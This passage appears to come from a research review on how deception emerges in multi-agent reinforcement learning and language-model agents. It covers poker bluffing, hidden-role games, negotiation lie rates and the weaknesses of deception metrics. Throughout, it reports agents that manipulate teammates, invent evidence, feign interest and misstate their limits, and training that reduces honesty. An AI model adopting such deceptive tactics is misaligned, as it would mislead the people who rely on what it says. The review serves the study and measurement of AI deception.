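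They report that their more optimistic result also holds for receivers that learn, as long as the receivers learn faster than the sender. If a receiver learns more slowly, they conjecture that the sender would keep overcorrecting for behaviour that had already changed, and that communication might collapse into babbling. Many practical cases probably involve a slower receiver, because a company may update its sales agent every week while its customers rarely encounter it.

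### A team that trusts its members

The cheap-talk simulations have one sender and one receiver, and neither starts with a reason to trust the other. In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok studied a group of agents that had already learned to rely on honest messages. The agents moved around a simulated grid and could message others within a certain distance. In the coverage task, an agent earned a reward each time it entered a cell that no agent had visited before. Another version of this task split the area with walls, and in a third task the agents had to find their way to assigned goals.

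Blumenkamp and Prorok first trained the whole team to maximise its total reward, and the agents learned to share what they observed. The researchers then replaced one member with an agent that received only its own reward, and trained it while the rest of the team stayed frozen. They did this both with and without allowing the new agent to send messages to its teammates. Finally, they trained the team again with the self-interested agent present. The table gives the average reward per agent.

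| Task | Agent | Frozen team, self-interested agent silent | Frozen team, self-interested agent sends messages | Retrained team, self-interested agent sends messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Self-interested | 45.5 | 103.7 | 32.9 |
| Coverage | Team members | 58.6 | 45.6 | 60.8 |
| Split coverage | Self-interested | 27.6 | 90.9 | 10.4 |
| Split coverage | Team members | 47.5 | 34.8 | 50.8 |
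| Path planning | Self-interested | 17.8 | 37.7 | 5.6 |
| Path planning | Team members | 28.0 | 8.9 | 27.1 |

In the coverage task, the self-interested agent earned a reward of 45.5 when it could not message its team, well below the 67.1 that members of the original team earned on average. When it could send messages, it earned 103.7 and its teammates' rewards fell. The pattern was the same in the other two tasks. Since the two variants differ in whether the agent could send messages, the messages must account for most of the gain.

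This agent competed with the others for a limited number of unvisited cells. It was not rewarded for harming them, but its training ignored their rewards. The training method also made manipulation easier to learn than usual. The communication channel was differentiable, so the update could trace how a small change in a message would alter the teammates' actions and how those actions would affect the agent's own reward. The seller's training could reinforce a claim that persuaded nobody, whereas Blumenkamp and Prorok's agent learned messages for their effect on others. That closely fits the functional definition of deception if the messages also gave the team false beliefs. The researchers trained a separate network to reconstruct an honest agent's observations from its messages, so that they could compare what an agent saw with what its messages implied.

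Retraining the team reversed the self-interested agent's advantage. In all three tasks the agent earned less than it had when it could not send messages, though scores varied widely between episodes, especially in path planning. The team recovered most of what it had lost. Its members were probably still using one another's messages, because in split coverage the retrained team averaged 50.8, while a cooperative team trained without any communication averaged 38.9. They may also have changed how they moved, so we cannot tell from the rewards alone how much of the recovery came from better judgement about whom to believe.

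### Frozen and learning receivers

A frozen receiver makes the sender's problem much simpler. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out that a learner can correctly treat other agents as part of its environment if their policies stay fixed. A frozen receiver's weaknesses stay in place while the sender searches for them, so experiments of this kind measure how exploitable a particular receiver is. The self-interested agent's 103.7 reflects the one trusting team it faced as much as the agent itself, and should not be read as a forecast of what agents would gain from deception if everyone kept learning.

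The haggling program of Lewis and colleagues also trained against a frozen partner, so the same caution applies. Its tactic of appearing interested in books that were worthless to it might have stopped working on a partner that could learn from seeing it often enough. Frozen receivers also exist outside the laboratory. A language model whose weights stay fixed between releases is one, unless it can adapt within a conversation or its developers rewrite its instructions. An agent that continues to learn could exploit such a model for as long as that version remains in use.

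Experiments with learning receivers test which kinds of misleading behaviour can last. In the cheap-talk simulations, the sender keeps exaggerating, but this mostly stops creating false beliefs. The conflict of interest instead reduces how much information the receiver gets. The success rate of deception is therefore a poor measure of the sender's honesty, because a receiver that ignores every message can't be deceived even if all of them are false. Giving the sender a share of the receiver's reward would reduce the bias that causes the misreporting, whereas making the receiver more sceptical only changes which misreports succeed.

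A sender may also meet a receiver that did not train with it. Suppose the sender has learned to report 0.9 for every state above 0.3. Its usual partner responds with 0.65, but a newcomer who takes the report at face value responds with 0.9, which is too high by 0.25 on average. The newcomer forms a false belief, although training never rewarded the sender for causing one. Calvano and colleagues found that when some receivers take messages literally during training, the sender tends to learn a vocabulary in which messages keep their natural meanings. That should make it easier for newcomers to understand, but training with literal receivers also gives a biased sender an opportunity to mislead them by exaggerating.

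## How self-play builds skill at bluffing and concealment

In cheap-talk games, exaggeration mostly stops creating false beliefs once the receiver learns to discount it. A bluff in poker can still mislead an opponent who knows exactly how often to expect one, because it looks the same as a bet on a strong hand. The opponent can't ignore the bet either, and must match it or give up the pot.

### Why the worst card should sometimes bet

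Kuhn poker is small enough to work out by hand. The deck has only a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put one unit into the pot and receive one card. The first player may bet another unit or check, which means passing without adding money. After a check, the second player has the same choice, and if both check, the player with the higher card takes the pot. A player facing a bet can fold, losing the unit they already put in, or call by matching the bet. After a call, the player with the higher card wins two units from the other.

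Suppose the first player holds the queen and checks. The second player is equally likely to hold the jack or the king. With the king, the second player should always bet, since betting never reduces their winnings and sometimes doubles them. The jack always loses a showdown, so a player holding it can win only by betting and getting the first player to fold. Let β be the probability that the second player bets when holding the jack.

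For every bet that comes from a king, β bets come from a jack. If the first player calls them all, it loses 2 to the king and wins 2β from the jack, a total of 2β − 2. If it folds every time, it loses 1 + β. The two choices are equally good when

2β − 2 = −(1 + β),

which gives β = 1/3. At that rate, a quarter of the second player's bets are bluffs.

The table shows why other rates do worse. It gives the first player's average result after checking the queen, including the hands in which the second player checks the jack and loses.

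| Probability of betting the jack | Queen always folds to a bet | Queen always calls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 0.2 | −0.20 | −0.40 |
| 1/3 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| 0.5 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| 1 | −1.00 | 0 |

If the opponent bluffs at a rate of 1/3, the first player loses a third of a unit on average whatever it does. At any other rate, the first player can lose less. If the opponent never bluffs, the first player can fold to every bet and lose only one unit when the opponent holds the king. If the opponent always bluffs, the first player can call every bet, winning two units against the jack as often as it loses two against the king.

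When the second player bets, the first player's probability that the second player holds the jack falls from one half to one quarter. If the second player does hold the jack, the bet carries −1 bit of information about its card on Skyrms's measure. The first player's estimate is correct over many hands but misleading in this one. Bluffing can therefore satisfy the functional definition of deception even between players who fully know each other's policies.

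### How self-play finds the bluff

A learner can discover this policy without any reward for bluffing as such. Let c be the probability that the first player calls with a queen, and suppose for simplicity that it always bets a king, so that a check tells a player with the jack that it faces the queen. Checking the jack then loses 1, while betting it earns 1 − 3c on average. The advantage of bluffing over checking is

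2 − 3c,

and from the table, the advantage of calling over folding is

(3β − 1)/2.

Bluffing therefore becomes more common while c is below 2/3, and calling becomes more common while β is above 1/3.

If the learner rarely bluffs at first, folding a queen works well and calls become rare. When random exploration leads it to bet with a jack, the bet usually wins the pot, so training reinforces it. Once it bluffs with more than one jack in three, calling with a queen becomes profitable. Once it calls with more than two queens in three, bluffing loses money and declines. The two rates may circle around 1/3 and 2/3 without settling. Playing against a mixture of earlier versions usually reduces the swings, because the learner then responds to an average of past behaviour.

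*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models through self-play in Kuhn poker, tic-tac-toe and a simple trading game. One model played both seats, and its prompt specified the seat. If it became better at calling bluffs, it immediately became a tougher opponent for its own bluffs. The update compared each result with the average for that game and seat, because one seat can have an advantage. In Kuhn poker, for example, the second player gains 1/18 of a unit per hand when both play perfectly. Without separate averages, the models stopped writing out their reasoning and did worse on academic benchmarks.

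Progress in self-play is hard to measure because the opponent improves too. At three points in training, the model won between 50.9% and 52.3% of games against its own version from 16 steps earlier. We would expect this whether both sides were improving together or neither was improving. Results against outside opponents are more informative. Against Gemini-2.0-Flash at Kuhn poker, the untrained model won 21.5% of games, a version trained only on poker won 48.5%, and one trained on all three games won 53.9%. A player choosing at random won 31.3%, so part of the improvement was probably just learning to play sensibly.

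Liu and colleagues measured wins, benchmark scores and the frequency of three reasoning patterns, including calculating expected values, so their results don't show whether the model learned to bluff well. Kuhn poker would be ideal for checking this, because a researcher could count how often the model bets the jack and compare that rate with one third.

Self-play can also stall. *Breaking the Impasse* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studied games with freer conversation, including a five-commodity trading game and Don't Say It, in which each player tries to trick the other into saying a secret word. If nearly every game ends the same way, the difference between each game's reward and the average, which drives the policy-gradient update, almost vanishes. In the trading game, ordinary self-play raised the training reward while the model's win rate against a fixed Gemini opponent fell.

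Wang and colleagues' method detects a stall by keeping a fast and a slow running average of the reward. When the two averages agree and outcomes vary little, it gives more weight to rare outcomes. Compared with SPIRAL's method, it raised a four-billion-parameter model's average win rate against three outside models from 45.9% to 56.7% in Don't Say It and from 16.8% to 32.4% in the trading game. They also found that the agents' messages became more varied. Neither win rate nor message variety separates deceptive wins from honest ones.

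### Concealing a role

A bluff in Kuhn poker is a single action with an almost immediate result, but a player in a hidden-role game must conceal its side throughout the game while pursuing a goal that might reveal it. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser, 2022) presents such a game, built for neural networks that learn from scratch. Four blue soldiers try to drag a general to the edge of a map, which takes at least two of them. A red soldier tries to find and shoot the general, and a green soldier earns points by harvesting trees. The blue and green soldiers cannot see which team anyone else is on. The soldiers cannot talk, so they reveal or conceal their roles only by how they move and shoot.

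Aitchison and colleagues trained some red agents on the game's rewards alone and gave others a bonus for misleading observers. When a soldier whose true role is r takes an action a, the bonus is, before scaling,

−log(P(r|a) / P(r)),

where P(r) and P(r|a) are the probabilities that another player assigns to the true role before and after the action. This is Skyrms's measure with the sign reversed, apart from the base of the logarithm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a blue player sees a one-in-five chance that a soldier is red, a one-in-five chance that it is green and a three-in-five chance that it is blue. The soldier then walks up to a tree. If green soldiers do this 60% of the time and the others 10% of the time, the chance that it is red falls to one in ten. A red soldier would earn log 2 for the move. Because the agent cannot observe other players' beliefs, it learns to estimate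 how they would interpret its actions.

The researchers ran each version four times. By the end of training, blue players assigned an average probability of 0.617 to players' true roles when red agents had the bonus and 0.707 when they did not. The 95% intervals, ±0.08 and ±0.07, overlap. Aitchison and colleagues calculate that blue would have scored 0.659 just by knowing how many soldiers each team had, and conclude that the deceptive agents left blue worse informed than if it had observed nothing. But 0.659 lies within both intervals, so that conclusion is less secure than it seems from the averages alone.

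The bonus had a modest effect on winning. Red loses 10 points after a rescue and gains 10 for killing the general. Its average score rose from −8.71 to −7.21, so it still lost most games. The blue team learned more slowly against deceptive opponents but eventually did about as well.

Red agents without the bonus did not learn to deceive. Aitchison and colleagues suggest that deception was either less valuable to red than they expected or too hard to discover. Surprisingly, green became increasingly deceptive without any bonus. They suspect that red had started posing as green, which made blue hostile to green soldiers. Green then had to hide its own role to survive, although it had no stake in what happened to the general.

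The researchers also had to keep the teams balanced, because one team sometimes became so dominant that learning stopped. In half of the training games, they removed a player from a randomly chosen team before the start. Training against an improving opponent helps only while the weaker side still wins often enough to learn what works.

### Speaking, detecting and lying

Language models can accuse one another and invent alibis. In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models to play a text version of *Among Us*. Four crewmates complete tasks in a grid of rooms while an imposter tries to kill them. When a crewmate reports a body, the survivors discuss who did it and vote on whom to eject.

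Besides rewarding wins, the researchers trained crewmates to name the imposter after each message. They also rewarded a crewmate's message according to how much it raised the other crewmates' total probability for the true imposter. The imposter received the same reward with the sign reversed. If an imposter's message lowered that probability from 0.5 to 0.3 for each of three crewmates, it would receive 0.6. Because the crewmates were language models, the researchers could read these probabilities from the probability each model gave to voting for each player.

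Most of the crewmates' improvement came from learning to detect the imposter. Detection practice alone raised the model's accuracy from 0.20 to 0.62. A model that could already identify imposters soon went back to voting for everyone with equal probability when it was trained only to win. Combining detection practice with training to win greatly increased the win rate. Adding the reward for persuasive messages brought a smaller gain, and crewmates trained with the full method won twice as often as those trained only to win. Sarkar and colleagues note that crewmates who had learned to detect the imposter shared their suspicions even without a reward for speaking.

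The paper describes the imposters' lies but does not count them. Trained imposters imitated the way crewmates talked and accused others in return, and crewmates sometimes believed them. Untrained imposters did this too, but less often, so training made an existing behaviour more common. Both sides then trained for several rounds against earlier versions of each other. The crewmates' win rate settled between 51% and 56%, which suggests that detection roughly kept pace with what the imposters learned.

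The crewmates also lied, often making up evidence to persuade others to eject the true imposter. In one sample game, a crewmate said that Red had killed Blue, who was alive and taking part in the discussion. Red was the imposter, and the crew ejected Red. The reward for speaking depended only on whether listeners moved towards the right suspect, so convincing invented evidence could earn as much reward as real evidence. Some of these statements may have been mistakes, since Sarkar and colleagues point out that small models can be bad at recalling events. Even so, a shared goal does not guarantee honest messages when training rewards persuasion on a single question.

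In a more recent preprint, *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) measure detection and influence separately. They first trained one player in six games, rewarding only wins. Results were erratic. In Werewolf, where villagers try to identify hidden killers among them, the average reward peaked at about 0.88 but ended near 0.38. The other players stayed fixed throughout training, so adapting opponents can't be the cause.

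Training models specifically to identify the werewolves worked better. Accuracy rose for every model tested, from about 0.46 to 0.65 for Qwen2.5-7B. To train models to influence votes, the researchers used a variant with a player called the Minion, who knows who the werewolf is and wins if the werewolf escapes the vote. They rewarded the Minion for drawing votes to an innocent player of its choice. For DeepSeek-7B, the rate at which votes hit that target rose by 28.7% and the werewolf side's win rate rose by 48.0%. For Qwen3-4B, the increases were only 2.1% and 4.1%.

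This comes closer to measuring deception than an overall win rate does, because the Minion knows that its target is innocent. It still counts votes rather than false statements or beliefs, and some players might have voted for the target anyway. A separate task based on the game Avalon controlled for how players would have voted anyway by having them vote on a proposed team before and after hearing the trained agent's message. All five models became better at moving the vote in the intended direction, but that direction was not necessarily misleading.

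In these experiments, self-play or training for wins did not reliably produce skilled deception in complicated social games. The clearest gains came when researchers directly rewarded agents for changing other players' beliefs or votes. Bluffing is much easier to learn in Kuhn poker, because the learner has only a few actions to try and can quickly see which ones work. Larger models might need less help, because they can already produce plausible lies and need only learn when to use them.

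### Bluffing outside the game

A bluff can be deception under the functional definition even when the rules allow it. Calling an agent dishonest usually also implies that it misled someone entitled to expect the truth, and poker players have no such expectation about one another's bets. *Multi-agent KTO* (2025), which trains language models to play Werewolf, compares deception in that game to bluffing in poker and calls it an accepted part of play. It also acknowledges that models could learn sophisticated deceptive behaviour this way.

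*BeHonest* (2024), a set of honesty tests for language models, casts the model as a werewolf in 162 game situations and classifies a reply as a lie if it conceals the role. A model that revealed its role would pass the test but play the game very badly. The score is therefore poor evidence about whether the model would lie to a user who wanted a truthful answer.

The invented evidence in *Among Us* is more worrying than an ordinary bluff because crewmates gave it to teammates who shared their goal and relied on the discussion to decide whom to trust. Sarkar and colleagues think this behaviour could be dangerous outside the game and recommend training agents to be truthful.

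The opposite assumption, that game training is harmless elsewhere, also needs evidence. *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (2023) states that its implementation cannot be directly applied to real-world situations. That may well be true of software built for a particular game, but it doesn't show whether a model trained on such games would become less honest in other conversations. If every game in training allows deception, the training cannot teach the model to distinguish these games from situations where deception is not allowed. The model might learn to mislead only its opponents in games, or to mislead anyone when it benefits from doing so.

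*SPIRAL* offers some indirect evidence about transfer between games. Liu and colleagues tested their models on Truth and Deception, a game the models had not trained on. Against Gemini-2.0-Flash, the untrained model won 49.6% of games and the model trained only on poker won 81.6%. But the model trained only on tic-tac-toe, which has no hidden information, won 79.9%. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from better general reasoning or familiarity with games rather than practice at bluffing. When the single-game models played one another at Truth and Deception, the poker model won only 45.4% of its games, a lower share than the tic-tac-toe and trading models won.

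The same comparison could test honesty directly. A researcher could train one copy of a model on poker and another on tic-tac-toe, then give both copies and the original an ordinary task in which the user expects the truth but a false statement would earn more. If only the poker copy became more likely to lie, that would be good evidence that bluffing had carried over. If both trained copies did, the more likely cause would be training to win.

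## How deception is measured, and how common it is before joint training

To find out whether learning poker makes a model less honest, a researcher needs to know how often it lied beforehand. Language models already mislead one another when merely placed in competition. In *Do Language Models Deceive?* (2026), models bidding for works of art acted deceptively in 44% of competitive interactions without being told to. If the same models deceived in 45% of interactions after training against one another, the training would have changed the rate very little.

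Baselines vary widely, partly because researchers count different things.

### One conversation, several scores

In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) compared several measures of deception on simulated conversations. In one task, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house. As an invented example, suppose the house has a garage but no backyard and is on a noisy street. The buyer's only false belief at the start is that the house has no garage.

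The buyer asks about all three features. The seller truthfully says that there is a garage. When the buyer asks about noise, the seller replies that the best bakery in town is five minutes away, which is true. It then claims that there is a large backyard. The buyer believes that there is both a garage and a large backyard, and takes the remark about the bakery to mean that the street is quiet.

| Measure | What it counts | Score |
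|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the known truth | False reports, out of all reports about the three features | 1 of 2 |
| Falsehood count | Messages that a judge considers false | 1 of 3 |
| Deception count | Messages that a judge considers deceptive | 1 or 2 of 3, depending on how the judge reads the bakery remark |
| Deceptive regret | Changes in the buyer's beliefs, per message | 3/3 = 1 |
| Belief misalignment | Increase in the buyer's errors, per message | (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33 |

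Comparing reports with the truth is easiest in games where every message is a report about a known state. In free conversation, researchers have to determine which remarks count as reports and whether they are false. They usually use a judge model for this, a separate language model that is given both the conversation and the facts.

The last two measures look at the receiver instead. Belief misalignment is

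(dₙ − d₀)/n,

where d₀ is the total gap between the buyer's beliefs and the truth before the seller speaks, and dₙ is the gap after the seller's nth message. If every belief is a simple yes or no, the gap is the number of facts the buyer has wrong. Another language model estimates these beliefs from the conversation. Deceptive regret uses the same estimates but adds up every change, so it treats learning the truth about the garage as if it were harm. In one of the sample conversations, an honest seller corrected both of the buyer's mistakes. Deceptive regret was close to the top of its usual range, while belief misalignment was −0.67, correctly indicating that the buyer had become better informed.

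Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 20 people to rate 60 conversations for deception. Belief misalignment correlated most strongly with their ratings, at 0.79, followed by deceptive regret at 0.74. The measures based on a judge's opinion of each message had correlations between 0.58 and 0.67. With so few conversations, the difference between belief misalignment and deceptive regret may well be due to chance.

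### Omission, error and intent

Counting false claims misses the remark about the bakery. Belief misalignment captures its effect, but only because the buyer started out believing that the street was noisy. If the buyer had always assumed that it was quiet, the seller's evasion would have changed nothing. The buyer would have had two facts wrong both before and after the conversation, and the score would have been zero, because the true answer about the garage would have cancelled out the lie about the backyard.

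This weakness affects a conversation that Abdulhai and colleagues present as evidence that their measure detects omission. A donor falsely believed from the start that a charity had a team of staff and volunteers and had already helped 100 children, and the charity worker never corrected either belief. The judge flagged none of the worker's messages as deceptive, but belief misalignment was 0.25.

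However, the donor was wrong about the same two facts at the start and just before the final estimate of its beliefs, and only that estimate raised the number to four. According to that estimate, the donor had come to doubt the project that most of the conversation was about and to believe that the charity had high administrative costs, yet it offered $1.50 of a possible $2. It seems more likely that the model estimating the beliefs made an error than that the worker's silence changed them. Without the final estimate, the score would have been zero, because the formula does not count existing false beliefs that the sender leaves uncorrected.

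Any measure that compares statements with the facts can count honest mistakes as lies. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) built a game in which agents manage resources, attack their neighbours and draw on a shared biosphere. The researchers told the agents that green energy would restore the biosphere, which was untrue in the game, so an agent that repeated this claim would be wrong but not lying.

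A fairer method is to compare an agent's statements with what the researchers told it. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a set of negotiation tests for language models, does this by giving the judge each side's private instructions as the only facts. The judge ignores arithmetic mistakes, but it may still count a misreading of the instructions as a lie. By this count, GPT-4.1 told about 33 lies per 100 messages, but some of these false statements may reflect confusion, since it calculated the value of its own deals correctly only 5% of the time.

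Intent is harder still to establish from a transcript. The judge used by Abdulhai and colleagues can only guess, from the words and the facts, whether each message was meant to deceive. The art auctions offer more evidence because the models' private reasoning differed from what they said in public, and the models also labelled their own tactics, for example as false disinterest. If a model's private reasoning shows interest in a painting while its public messages express indifference, it probably misled on purpose. But the labels are also generated text, and a model might name a tactic only because it was asked to.

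### Rates before joint training

Zhu and colleagues had 13 models negotiate with one another over a job offer, a licensing deal and a contractor's fee. The models were not trained against one another for the study. GPT-5 acted as judge and counted a lie whenever a negotiator invented a fact, such as an order from its boss, or misstated its own limits or the rules. Per 100 messages, it counted about 11 lies from Grok-4, 32 from Claude Sonnet 4.5, 34 from GPT-5.2 and 40 from Gemini 3 Pro. The smaller Grok-3-Mini told only 3 per 100 in the job and licensing negotiations.

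This count excludes many familiar bargaining tricks. The judge did not treat stated preferences or vague remarks, such as a complaint about a tight budget, as lies. The haggling program that appeared to want worthless books would have scored zero. A bidder that feigned disinterest in a painting probably would have too, although the auction study counts this as deception. The two studies could therefore report very different rates for the same behaviour.

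The rates also depend on what the models are negotiating about. When only a price was at stake, the lie rate rose from 6 to 47 per 100 messages for o4-mini-high and from 23 to 50 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but fell from 48 to 24 for Gemini 3 Pro. Zhu and colleagues suggest that someone haggling over a single price has to rely on claims about costs or rival quotes that the other side cannot check. That is plausible, but it does not explain the drop for Gemini 3 Pro.

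A model's deception rate can change with its prompts, even in the same negotiations. Zhu and colleagues added prompts that made each model track the other side's position and plan its next move in private. GPT-4.1's rate rose from 33 to 46, while Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 27 to 19. A developer who adds a planning step at the same time as joint training could easily mistake the effect of one for that of the other.

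The choice of judge may matter just as much. Eight judge models scored the same negotiations and agreed only weakly about lies, scoring 0.33 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. GPT-5's counts correlated with those of two human annotators at 0.76, compared with only 0.21 for DeepSeek-V3's.

Hidden-role games produce a different kind of deception. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 text-based games of *Among Us* with Llama 3.2 playing every role. They used Gemini to sort the agents' statements into falsification, concealment and equivocation (vague or noncommittal language that misleads). Equivocation made up 91.2% of the labelled statements, falsification 2.2% and concealment 0.7%. The rest were missing or impossible to classify.

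The scheme had no category for honest statements, so these figures are not lie rates. One of its examples of equivocation, "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened," is something an innocent crewmate could truthfully say. The result is still good evidence that these agents seldom told outright lies that the classifier could recognise. It also fits Starace and colleagues' finding that their game character deceived mostly by misdirection.

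Bhandary and colleagues studied a game in which agents can announce whom they will attack next. A researcher can compare the announcement with the action, though a mismatch may also reflect a change of plan. The researchers varied whether agents had permission to lie, and they report that deception appeared even without it. Permission made deception more frequent, mainly through bluffing and diversion rather than direct backstabbing. Agents lied less when they could see the state of the biosphere.

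Deception can also arise among agents that are supposed to be working together. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a relay in which one agent has information that the others lack and passes on a report. It can improve its own payoff by omitting, distorting or inventing details. The agents further down the line then act on the report, and the task appears to have succeeded. Counting failed tasks would miss this deception, so researchers have to compare the report with what the first agent knew. Across this and four related experiments on incentives, Huang and colleagues found that warnings often did not stop agents from exploiting the situation while they still benefited from doing so.

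The belief-based baseline needs the most careful interpretation. Abdulhai and colleagues report that models deceived in about 26% of turns by default, which matches the average deception count across their four tasks. Average belief misalignment was 0.41, but this is not a share of messages or conversations. In the house task, raw scores generally ranged from −1 to 0.5, and the researchers rescaled them to between 0 and 1. If the rescaling was linear, a conversation that left the buyer no better or worse informed would score about 0.67. The average in this task was 0.42, which suggests that buyers on average ended up closer to the truth, even though they had not been told to be suspicious.

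The same problem affects comparisons between models. Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.20 on the house task, and the version tuned to follow instructions scored 0.67, which the paper describes as a 235% increase in deception. On the raw scale, buyers apparently learned a good deal from the first model and almost nothing, on balance, from the second. The difference is large, but its size as a percentage depends on where the scale starts.

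The two kinds of measure also rank the tasks differently. Of the four tasks, the game of dividing books, hats and balls had the highest deception count and the lowest belief misalignment. The charity task had the highest belief misalignment but a deception count of only 17%. Either measure could still track changes in one model on one task, and Abdulhai and colleagues later use belief misalignment as a penalty in training.

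These studies also cover different models. Abdulhai and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and open models with up to 70 billion parameters. PieArena includes much stronger models, though they are no longer at the frontier. The *Among Us* results come from a single model family, so the rarity of outright lies there may be due more to Llama 3.2 than to the game.

### Whether lying wins

If lying already improves an agent's results before joint training, training for results can reinforce it. Zhu and colleagues looked for a connection between lying and results in 3,270 deals from the job and licensing negotiations. On average, a negotiator that told one more lie per message than its opponent took a 3.2 percentage point larger share of the joint gains. Gaps that wide were unusual, and a more typical gap was associated with an advantage of about 1.9 points.

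The analysis controlled for which two models were negotiating, so the result does not simply mean that better negotiators also lie more. It also controlled for a judge's rating of each side's reputation. But a negotiator that holds out for better terms has more chances to invent reasons for refusing, and the extra share may come from holding out rather than from lying. The analysis covered only deals that left both sides better off, so it excludes any lies that caused a negotiation to collapse. GPT-5 was the most successful model across all the negotiations, and it told 23 lies per 100 messages, far fewer than Gemini 3 Pro.

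Milkowski and Weninger found no type of deception that reliably predicted who won at *Among Us*. Deception may still have helped, because an imposter already under suspicion may become more evasive and then lose anyway. They also found more equivocation in games with more ejections, which they interpret as a response to social pressure. A simpler explanation is that every ejection requires a meeting, which gives the agents more chances to speak.

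A better test would restart the same negotiation many times from just before a lie. In half the runs, the researcher would replace the false claim with a neutral remark and leave the price offer unchanged. Any consistent difference in the outcome would be due to the claim. Researchers could repeat the test after joint training, using the same frozen partner both times. Otherwise, a partner that had become more gullible could make the sender look like a better liar.

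## Language models trained to bargain with each other

Lewis and colleagues first trained their haggling program to imitate people, using 5,808 typed negotiations between online workers. The program then played 4,086 simulated negotiations for points against an imitation model that was kept fixed. After every four updates from this play, the researchers updated the program once on the human negotiations to keep its English close to the workers'.

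The second stage mostly taught the program to beat the imitation model, against which it averaged 7.1 points to the model's 4.2. Against people, it averaged only 4.3 points to their 5.0, because about a third of the negotiations ended without a deal. The imitation model had scored 4.7 against people. The program tended to rephrase the same demand turn after turn, which worked better on the imitation model than on people, who often preferred to walk away with nothing.

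### Where the feigned interest came from

Lewis and colleagues believed that the program had learned to feign interest in worthless items simply by pursuing points. *When is it permissible for artificial intelligence to lie?* cites the same result as an example of dialogue agents learning to deceive from human negotiators. The online workers had a reason to bluff, because their instructions urged them to get as many points as they could and a maximum score added 5 cents to their pay of 15 cents.

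Both explanations could be right, since the program may have learned the tactic from people, and training or search may then have made it more frequent. People made ordinary requests for the books when they wanted them, and the program's request misleads only because the books were worth nothing to it. When the imitation model played itself, 76% of its messages appeared word for word in the human data. In the published example, the search before each message chose among only ten candidates the program had drafted, so the request can't have been very unlikely before the search.

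Counting how often players ask for items worthless to them and later give them up could settle whether the program learned from reward to feign interest. The human data include every player's item values, so a researcher could make this count for people. The same count for the imitation model, and for versions with only the reward training or only the search, would show what each stage added. Without these counts, the example is good evidence that a bargaining program can feign interest, but weak evidence that reward training is the cause.

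### Bargaining over groceries

Miceli-Barone and colleagues compared honesty before and after training. Their game resembles the single sale described earlier, except that each side sends a message with its price. If the prices do not meet, each side sees what the other sent, and the two can try again.

Each agent knew its own limit, or reservation price, and the researchers varied whether it also knew the other's. Both agents knew the other's limit in one condition, only the seller did in a second, only the buyer did in a third, and neither did in the last. An agent that did not know the other's limit still knew the range it came from.

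GPT-5.2 then read the messages, the prices and both agents' true limits, and scored the honesty of any agent whose limit was hidden from the other.

| Score | Agent's conduct |
|---|---|
| 0 | Lies outright about its limit |
| 1 | Makes misleading claims that are not technically false |
| 2 | Does not mislead, but withholds information that would work against it |
| 3 | Is fairly open about its limit while still pursuing a good price |
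| 4 | Helps the other side even at its own expense |

The judge also rated how readily an uninformed agent believed the other agent, from 0 (dismisses everything) to 4 (trusts completely). The honesty scale combines truthfulness with openness, so a seller that stops volunteering its cost drops from 3 to 2 even if it says nothing false.

Five untrained models scored well below 2. When only one side knew both limits, that side's average honesty was between 1.01 and 1.26, depending on the model and the role. The uninformed side was mildly trusting, with averages between 2.25 and 2.69.

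The informed side got the worse deal, which is the opposite of what bargaining theory predicts. The buyer captured between 58% and 70% of the available gains when only the seller knew both limits, and the seller captured between 62% and 68% when only the buyer knew them. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that the informed side's claims were not credible enough to move the price, while the uninformed side's opening offers moved it in that side's favor.

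A possible reason is that knowing the other side's limit makes an agent's opening demand more modest. Suppose the buyer of a kilogram of rice would pay up to $2.55 and the seller would accept $1.65, the averages for that product. An uninformed buyer might open at $1.20, the lowest limit it thinks the seller could have. A seller who knows the buyer's limit has no reason to ask for more than $2.55. If the seller opens at that price and they settle midway between their openings, they trade at about $1.88 and the buyer gets 75% of the gains. A seller who did not know the limit might have opened at $3.00, and settling midway would then have split the gains equally. In one sample negotiation where neither side knew the other's limit, both agents described in their private notes choosing their openings in roughly this way.

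The results from untrained models don't show that lying increased a model's share of the gains. Miceli-Barone and colleagues plot each model's honesty against its average share, and all five models cluster around one half. That was almost inevitable, because each model played against itself in both roles and the two shares add up to 1 whenever there is a deal. PieArena, which paired different models, found that the side that lied more got a slightly larger share.

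### Training one side

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. They used two policy-gradient methods, GRPO and CISPO. GRPO stops reinforcing a word once its probability has risen by about a fifth within an update, whereas CISPO lets every word keep contributing to the update. Both rewarded the model only for its own share of the gains, with a small penalty for drifting from the original model.

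They trained the model only as a buyer in some runs and only as a seller in others. The trained side was given both limits and negotiated with the untrained model, whose weights stayed frozen. The table shows changes relative to the untrained model in the same negotiations. Prices and gains are fractions of the gap between the two limits, and honesty is on the scale from 0 to 4.

| Change after training | Buyer, GRPO | Buyer, CISPO | Seller, GRPO | Seller, CISPO |
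|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | −0.45 | −0.46 | +0.35 | +0.47 |
| Trained agent's honesty | −0.35 | −0.36 | −0.44 | −0.72 |
| Trained agent's gain | +0.34 | +0.37 | +0.31 | +0.18 |

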